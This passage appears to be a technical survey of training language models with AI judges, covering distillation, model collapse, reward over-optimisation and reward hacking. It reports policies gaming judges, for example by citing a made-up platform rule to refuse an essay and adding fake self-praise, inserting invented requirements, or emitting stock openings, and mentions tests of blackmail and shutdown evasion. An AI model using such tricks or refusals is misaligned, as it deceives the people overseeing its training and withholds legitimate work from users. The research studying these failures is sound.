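If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely in that position. If the student's probability is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.6, the advantage is +1.1. In GRPO, a judge's score applies to a whole rollout, so one bad line in a long proof counts against all the good ones. According to *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on-policy distillation is efficient because it gives a signal for each token, and robust because it uses the student's own positions. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to a chess teacher who grades a novice's own moves. A grandmaster's games are less useful to the novice, who will rarely reach the positions in them.

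The comparison works only if both models divide text into the same tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that they must also receive the conversation in the same format, or the calculation compares mismatched positions without raising an error. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a token mismatch can penalise text with the correct meaning. These conditions favour teachers from the student's own model family, which are also the most likely to pass on hidden traits.

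In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) measured how much the student's own rollouts contribute. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and independently varied whether the student or the teacher generated the rollouts, the direction of the KL divergence, and the size of the updates. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's rollouts and 73% with the teacher's.

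The direction of the KL mattered more. Forward KL penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write, and it produced scores of 71% to 73% regardless of the source of the rollouts. Reverse KL, used in the formula above, penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, and its scores ranged from 35% to 72%. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, students trained on their own rollouts scored 10–15% higher, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

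This evidence for on-policy distillation is weaker than the method's popularity suggests, but the test was not very demanding. The teacher's answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, so mistakes had little room to compound. On mathematics problems with answers of about 622 tokens, training on the student's own rollouts with reverse KL worked best at the smaller update size, though each setting was run only once. In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Most students switched to Spanish almost completely, while those trained on their own rollouts with reverse KL largely kept to English. The teacher apparently still assigned reasonable probability to English continuations after an English beginning, so training this way may also limit how much of a teacher's style the student copies.

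### When the teacher is a poor judge

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the reverse KL at the positions the student reaches is equivalent to maximising the teacher's log-probability of each token plus a term that rewards variety. The teacher therefore acts as a judge, and it too has to score text unlike its own.

In one successful run, a 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 20.9% to 37.1% on three years of a mathematics competition, close to its teacher's 39.3%. In another setting, an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from Qwen3-4B. Its training loss looked healthy throughout, but by the end 99.4% of its answers ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in only 2.1% of its own answers, and none were severely repetitive.

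The teacher already favored long, repetitive attempts before training began. Once a text has repeated the same sentence several times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, and teacher and student both give it a high probability. Because their probabilities nearly match, the penalty is close to zero, whereas a genuine but clumsy attempt is penalized at many tokens. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) also describes the teacher's guidance vanishing in such loops. Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher but excluded rollouts that hit the length limit from the updates, which reduced the damage and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Fine-tuning the student first also helped, because it produced fewer loops for the teacher to reward.

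Other work finds problems in less extreme cases. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* reports that the teacher's signal gets noisier late in long rollouts, where exposure bias does the most harm. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* compared the teacher's guidance with the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. The two agreed more on the student's wrong attempts than on its correct ones, where the guidance tended to be noise. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a higher-scoring teacher isn't enough; the teacher must also think in a way that is compatible with the student's and offer abilities that the student has not already met in training.

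The strongest models have no better teacher to learn from. Lambert describes how Cursor handled this with its coding model Composer 2.5. A judge looks for common bugs in the model's trajectories and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model then learns to match what it would have written with the hint. If the judge flagged a bug that wasn't there, the mistaken hint would affect the training target for every token after it.

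### Losing variety over repeated rounds

Even successful distillation can leave a model with a narrower range of answers. Cui and colleagues gave the student from their successful run 256 attempts at each problem before and after training. They gave the untrained student up to 1,024 attempts at any problem that only the trained one had solved, and checked the solutions by hand. This left no problems that only the trained student could solve. The untrained student solved 73 problems and the trained one 65. The extra attempts account for some of that gap, but training evidently made existing solutions easier to reach without adding new ones. In both the successful and the failed run, answers to the same problem became more alike.

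Repeating the cycle can compound the loss. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first. They called the process model collapse. Chance alone can start it. If one text in 1,000 uses an unusual style, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, which would leave a model trained only on that batch with no example of the style to learn from. *SynthSentry* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which the rare end of the distribution is cut off rather than thinned evenly. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all became less varied.

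Lambert now calls model collapse "an outdated worry", because it mostly happens when a single model is trained on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. The two positions are compatible, since few developers train models that way.

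Keeping the old data makes a large difference. In a simple example, each round copies 100 texts at random from a pool that starts with 100. If the copies replace the pool, the chance that two randomly chosen texts differ falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. If the copies are added to the pool, it stays above 99% of that value. This agrees with proofs surveyed in *Context Collapse* (2026) that adding synthetic text to the original human data, without replacing any, limits the drift. The survey also reports a theorem that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, though the model would plateau rather than decline into nonsense. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that enough human data prevents collapse, but argues that small fixed shares do not and that the necessary amount is larger than earlier work implied.

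These results say little about a judge that selects the data, and selection narrows the output even when chance does not. Take the earlier filter that favoured a feature unrelated to quality and raised its share from 20% to 65.5% of answers in five rounds. Suppose that each new model now trains on the accepted answers mixed with a fixed share of the original human data, in which the feature stays at 20%. The feature eventually settles at these levels:

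| Human data in each round | Answers with the feature |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 29% |

Adding a very small amount of human data hardly helps here. Adding each accepted batch to a growing pool slows the feature's spread, so it reaches only 32% after five rounds, but the feature keeps spreading as the original texts become a smaller part of the pool. A strong quality filter, one of Lambert's remedies, keeps mistakes from accumulating but also favors the same kinds of text every round. This gradual narrowing seems a more realistic concern than outright collapse for post-training, which usually runs for a limited number of rounds on a model already trained on a great deal of human text.

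A developer can also reward variety directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trains a model to write several solutions and then combine them into one. In the first stage, the model earns a reward if any solution in a group is correct, so repeating a solution doesn't increase the reward. In the second stage, the reward depends only on the combined answer.

### Updating the judge along with the policy

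If a changing policy makes the judge less accurate, the natural response is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers. In the earlier example, answers with invented theorems make up 5% of the original validation set but 16% of what the policy writes after ten rounds. A fresh batch of the same size would therefore give the judge about three times as many examples to learn from.

What the judge learns from that batch depends on who labels it. If a person looks up the invented theorems and marks them as wrong, the judge can learn to check. If the labels come from the judge's own verdicts, the invented theorems are labelled correct, and the judge learns to accept them with more confidence. The policy and judge then agree more and more while both become less accurate. In DeepSeek-V4, one network both answers and scores, so the judge is always up to date with the policy, but an update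 that introduces errors in one can also introduce them in the other.

The two main experiments avoided this by bringing in outside information. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used the larger GPT-OSS-120B to mark the policy's solutions for the judge, and Bao and colleagues used known answers. Bao and colleagues warn that without labelled solutions their model might keep repeating wrong answers until training fails. Neither experiment tested whether the policy and judge would drift together without the outside information, so the case for that danger rests more on argument than on measurement. Outside labels are not always enough. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge the same size as the policy on the policy's own solutions. The policy trained with that judge averaged 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when the same judge was left untrained.

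Changing the judge also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the average reward rises from 0.7 to 0.8 after an update, the policy may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. To check, a developer can have every version of the judge score the same saved answers, which have been labelled by people or against an answer key. If a new version accepts more of the wrong answers, it has become more lenient. As the policy changes, the saved answers will become less like the ones it currently produces, so the developer needs to add new answers periodically and have them labelled independently of the judge.

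## Reward hacking against a language-model judge

Early in training, a judge's score and the policy's actual quality usually rise together, because most of what a reasonable judge rewards is worth having. Later, quality levels off and often falls while the judge's score keeps rising. The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score (the proxy) minus the score that a more trusted evaluator (the gold standard) gives the same outputs. Kenton and colleagues found that this gap widened in mathematics, Wang and colleagues found the same with planted preferences, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same for self-play on grade-school problems.

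### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this curve for the reward models of the time. Human labels were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

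They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

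Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

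Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same proxy-gold gap. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

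Random error in the judge does not easily explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and the share of each extra point that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, only half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, but quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that quality can fall only if the noise distribution has a different shape or there is some other failure, such as the judge consistently overrating one kind of answer.

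They found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of labelled comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

The derivation treats the quality of each possible answer as a draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws beats the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and picking it gives a KL divergence K of about log n, so the gain grows with the square root of K. But M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers, so no policy can use the comparisons to do better than picking the best of those answers. Beyond that point, a larger K only gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model.

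The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that adding comparisons helps slowly, since going from 10,000 to 100 million would double log M but raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula doesn't apply directly to a prompted language-model judge, which was not trained on a countable set of comparisons.

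### Which loophole a policy finds first

Some exploits require the policy to write almost nothing. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which the policy's output collapsed into stock openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct even though it had the reference answer. Training judges on 20,000 such openings labelled as wrong later brought the acceptance rate close to zero. General-purpose models have improved unevenly since then. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of problems.

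A flaw like this affects training only if the policy happens to produce the right string. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate an exposure for each pattern before training starts:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 1% of responses earns about two. The policy will therefore not necessarily exploit the judge's worst flaw.

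To test this, the researchers planted the patterns in a small policy's fine-tuning data at different rates and trained the policy with seven judges. It exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 planted runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in only six.

All 12 runs used hard problems, and the way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains why. If the judge accepts two answers in a group of eight, each gets an advantage of +1.73, compared with +0.77 if it accepts five, as it might on an easier problem. Few honest attempts pass on a hard problem, so an empty answer that passes gets a larger advantage and the update reinforces it more.

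In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had originally used to exploit the judge. This delayed reward hacking by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other before the policy found another pattern.

Without planting, however, this 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study is therefore better evidence about which flaw a policy will exploit first than about how often exploitation happens. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw happened without planting.

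### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, repeats Gao and colleagues' design with language-model judges. The gold judge is GPT-OSS-120B. The training judges are Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained to copy its scores, some with its reasoning and some without. The researchers used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

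Training with judges that did not reason led to reward hacking at every judge size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then dropped sharply. Larger judges generally raised the peak gold-judge score and delayed the drop, but did not prevent it.

Two remedies failed with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training did not stop the policy from hacking the reward at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, did not stop the policies from learning to exploit it.

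The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to prevent reward hacking when measured only by the gap between proxy and gold scores. The gold judge's scores for policies trained with them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly.

The researchers read more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers, and all of them used the same strategy. For example, one prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It marked its answer as finished, then added a note, worded like an outside assessment, that praised the refusal. Finally, it supplied text for the made-up rule, which banned exactly what the user had asked for.

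GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, and gave the answer a 9, despite instructions to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate the judge. The researchers added further warnings about this trick, but they did not help.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge, again out of 100, did not predict which policies would appear to succeed.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' later scores from the gold judge |
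|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rise |

The third and fourth judges agree with the gold judge almost equally often, yet training policies against them produced opposite results. The paper concludes that training an effective judge requires access to the gold judge's reasoning. A less favorable explanation is that a judge that copies another's reasoning may also favor the same arguments, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also fools the original. The invented rules fit this explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. Copying was not enough by itself, since policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, or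 with an 8-billion-parameter one that had learned from very brief reasoning, also got worse by the gold judge's scores.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and not far behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include difficult programming and mathematics questions.

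Hard prompts did not always protect against reward hacking, however. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers added requirements worded as if they were part of the user's request, and met them. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for real requirements, which biased it toward the policy's answer.

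A policy that has learned to hack one judge can also score well with a second, stronger "gold" judge, because the two may share the same weakness. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising one is only weak evidence against it. Milder hacks can also go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy became worse at following instructions, yet its Arena-Hard score was 10.5%, compared with 10.3% before training.

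It is unclear how widely the invented-rule trick would work. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and the researchers did not use Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge. The Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's score on the benchmark. Still, two capable judges failed to detect a trick that a person could have spotted by reading a handful of answers.

### Checking the training judge against a panel

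Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to depend less on any single evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts in each subject. The panel gave credit for a criterion only if all three judges said the answer met it. The panel and the training judge saw the same answers and rubrics, so any difference between their scores came from the judges.

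Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at what the policy had just learned. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the one before, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the policy gains credit for 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because a credit counts as exploitation only if every judge rejects it.

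With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new credit was undeserved by the end. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 around the middle of training, then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

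Even before training, roughly a third of the credit GPT-4o-mini gave the policy's answers on medical criteria was undeserved. It wrongly credited only 10.3% of the criteria, but the panel thought the answers met fewer than a third of them.

The medical policies' scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%. This check used new rubrics and a different language model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers, but physicians did not grade them.

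Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of error, which the museum prompt can illustrate:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. It might accept a list in which only three of the five artifacts have a note on their significance.
- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated. It might decide that a vivid description implies why an artifact matters.
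- In 29.4%, it accepted something related but different, such as a note on how an artifact was made.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. The policy wrote more and more answers of the kind that judges already marked too generously, and apparently did not need to find an unusual exploit.

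### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which requires no judge at all. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable those same answers are under the policy with the rubric and without it:

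gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these answers more likely. A gap of −0.5 means that removing the rubric lowers the probability of a typical token by about 39%. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers to ordinary prompts become more like those it would give with the rubric in the prompt.

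This is a useful target because the policy does far better when it can see the rubric. Before training, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75 with the rubric visible, about twice the best score reached without the rubric after training with GPT-4o-mini. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the gap between the two scores was not closing simply because the answers written with the rubric had got worse.

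In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge and policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so it is unclear how reliably the gap's peak coincides with the panel's.

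More fundamentally, the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it compares what the policy writes with what it would write if it were following the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers without the rubrics on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings show how training changed the answers.

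| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

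During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the rubric included a safety disclaimer, the policy provided it 60.4% of the time, up from 25.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, which seems to be mostly because they contained more claims of every kind. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, it made more false claims, but they were not a larger share of its claims.

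A more accurate judge only partly solves this problem. In ratings made without rubrics, using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the training judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best case, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy beat the untrained model only 37.6% of the time. The self-internalization gap could not be used to detect the loss in the GPT-OSS-120B runs, because it kept closing until the end of training.

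The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These seem reasonable for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer that the rubrics encouraged. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied individual criteria, and the panel agreed with them about as well as experts typically agree with each other. However, the experts did not compare the trained and untrained policies' answers. The loss also varied with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the same medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

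## Self-judging and errors that several judges share

A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to judge it, and human judges are slow and expensive, which leaves the model itself. Self-judging makes sense if the model can recognise faults in a finished answer that it fails to avoid while writing one. If it can't, training rewards those faults. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 include clear cases of both outcomes.

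### One model in every role

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) used a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for every job in the pipeline. The outside inputs were a written specification of good behaviour, adapted partly from the one Anthropic publishes for Claude, and some prompts listing subject areas and kinds of threat. The model designs training tasks in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the user has authorisation, so the right response to one is wrong for the other. It also writes a rubric for each task. The same model then checks that each rubric fits the specification and separates a good sample answer from bad ones. It must also fail at least one task in each pair when it attempts both. This process produced 7,137 pairs.

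Fine-tuning followed the deliberative alignment recipe, except that the model judged its own answers. It discarded any of the 16 answers to each prompt that it judged to violate the specification, and was trained on the remaining answer that met the most rubric criteria. The reward for reinforcement learning was the share of rubric criteria the answer met, multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections it complied with.

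Zhang and colleagues then tested the results on benchmarks that the model had not designed. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests. Agentic Misalignment gives the model control of a company's email, shows it that it is about to be replaced, and records how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks or murder. InstrumentalEval tests for power-seeking, such as evading shutdown.

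| Test | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 | GPT-4o |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 | GPT-4o |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 | GPT-5-nano |

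None of the graders is a Qwen model, so the gains can't come from a grader favouring its own model's answers. The training also used only single exchanges, while AgentHarm and Agentic Misalignment have the model act over many steps. Zhang and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise an alignment test, which remains a concern.

The self-judging's contribution to this improvement is less clear. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own specification-guided answers to simpler prompts, without a judge. Agentic Misalignment fell to 11.6 and the AgentHarm score to 15.5. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model imitating how it behaves when it can read the specification. They had left the judge out of this run because, in a pilot, it passed every such answer in the sample. The answers may all have been good, or the judge may have been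 too lenient, and the pilot doesn't show which.

The model's verdicts mattered more when it was designing tasks. When reinforcement learning used first drafts of the tasks, which the model had not yet checked and revised, the final Agentic Misalignment score was 20.3 instead of 9.0, though the AgentHarm score hardly changed.

The rubrics mattered too. When the specification was the only basis for the reward, the Agentic Misalignment score fell to 16.0, but the AgentHarm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. Both AgentHarm figures have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise may be chance, but 26.7 is clearly worse than the 14.9 reached with rubrics included. Rubrics cover particular facts of the task, so a lenient judge probably has less discretion than when it applies a broad principle. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same specification-only reward lowered the AgentHarm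 score to 16.4 when the model trained on the simpler prompts.

### Answers that are easy to check

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, chose problems that are much easier to check than to solve. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, to reach a target, such as 19. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but anyone can check it in two steps. The judge was a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the same model the policy started from, and it received only the text that the policy had marked as its answer.

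Even here, the policy learned to exploit three of the four judge prompts that Simonds and colleagues tried. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge stayed in agreement with a formal checker, and the policy improved by about 20% whether the judge or the checker provided the reward.

Integrals have the same asymmetry, since an answer can be checked by differentiating it. The 7-billion-parameter model generated its own practice problems and judged its own solutions, and reached 43% on the qualifying exam for a student integration contest at MIT, an 8% improvement. The exam has only 20 questions, so this is a modest result. A stronger solver trained with GPT-4o as its judge rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. Training with a judge can evidently produce a policy that is better at the task than the judge, at least where solutions are easy to verify.

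### More convincing errors

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, judge its own answers without an answer key, and learn by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The policy had to reply in a rigid format with its reasoning mode off, which held its accuracy to about 21%. Zhou also checked every final answer against the known one and kept the results hidden from the models.

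After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the test set had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy had fallen from 0.209 to 0.202. The wrong answers that now passed were shorter on average than those that had passed before, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap between the judge's scores and accuracy stopped growing, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The judge's reward, rather than DPO, had therefore caused the gap to grow.

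A little algebra shows how bad such a gap can get. Let A be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes correct answers at a rate of 1 − m and wrong ones at a rate of f, so

pass rate = A × (1 − m) + (1 − A) × f

Subtracting the accuracy leaves the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

gap = (1 − A) × f − A × m

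In one of Zhou's three runs, f ended at 0.906 and m at about 0.035. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap is about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that f = 1 and m = 0, and it then equals 1 − A.

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so no experiment could violate this bound if A is the policy's accuracy when the pass rate is measured. Zhou's claim that the bound is falsifiable holds only if A is the accuracy before training, and even then the bound could fail only if training made the policy less accurate. The bound is still useful because it shows how much a policy could gain by fooling its judge.

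| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The low accuracy in the first two rows is artificial, since Qwen3-4B answers most such problems correctly when it is allowed to reason. But developers want to train on problems that their model usually gets wrong, so low accuracy is common in practice. Zhou also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally about recent programming problems. Before any training, its accuracy was 0.30 and its own judgments exceeded that by 0.275. When the judge picked the program it rated highest from 16 candidates, the gap was 0.588, compared with 0.20 for a single candidate on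 the same measure. The share of programs that passed their unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Adding more judges

If one judge accepts too many wrong answers, a developer might use several. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B judge the same word-problem answers as the Qwen judge, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three passed it. This panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three runs. Llama alone accepted 57%. The panel also passed only about 64% of the correct answers.

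Zhou explains this with a shared signal. Suppose each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, s, and judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s). If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

The left side is the rate at which the panel accepts a wrong answer, and the right side is the same rate for a panel of unrelated judges. Under these assumptions, a panel can at best match a panel of unrelated judges. The table compares the two rates.

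| Answers judged | Each judge's false-positive rate | If judges were unrelated | Actual panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, before self-play | 65%, 48%, 76% | 24% | 44% |
| Word problems, after self-play | 91%, 57%, 92% | 47% | 55% |
| Programs, no self-play | 45%, 60%, 26% | 7% | 16% |

After self-play, the panel let through 55%, while three equally lenient judges with unrelated errors would have let through 47%. Shared errors therefore added only 8 percentage points, compared with 20 before self-play. Training defeated the panel mostly by making each judge less accurate, and less by pushing the answers toward errors that all three missed.

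On programs, shared errors more than doubled the panel's false-positive rate, but two of the three judges were Qwen models, which may explain part of the increase. The panel still accepted fewer of the wrong programs (16%) than its strictest member did (26%).

The shared-signal assumption is harder to test, because nobody measured plausibility. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers did correlate, at 0.29 to 0.38. This is consistent with the assumption but could have other causes, such as some problems being harder to check than others. The assumption also rules out the case in which panels work best, where judges have opposite weaknesses. Suppose half of the wrong answers contain an arithmetic slip and half misread the question. One judge accepts 10% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings, and another does the reverse. Each judge accepts half of all wrong answers, but only 9% are accepted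 by both. That share would be 25% if the judges' verdicts were unrelated, and 41% if both judges were weak on misreadings.

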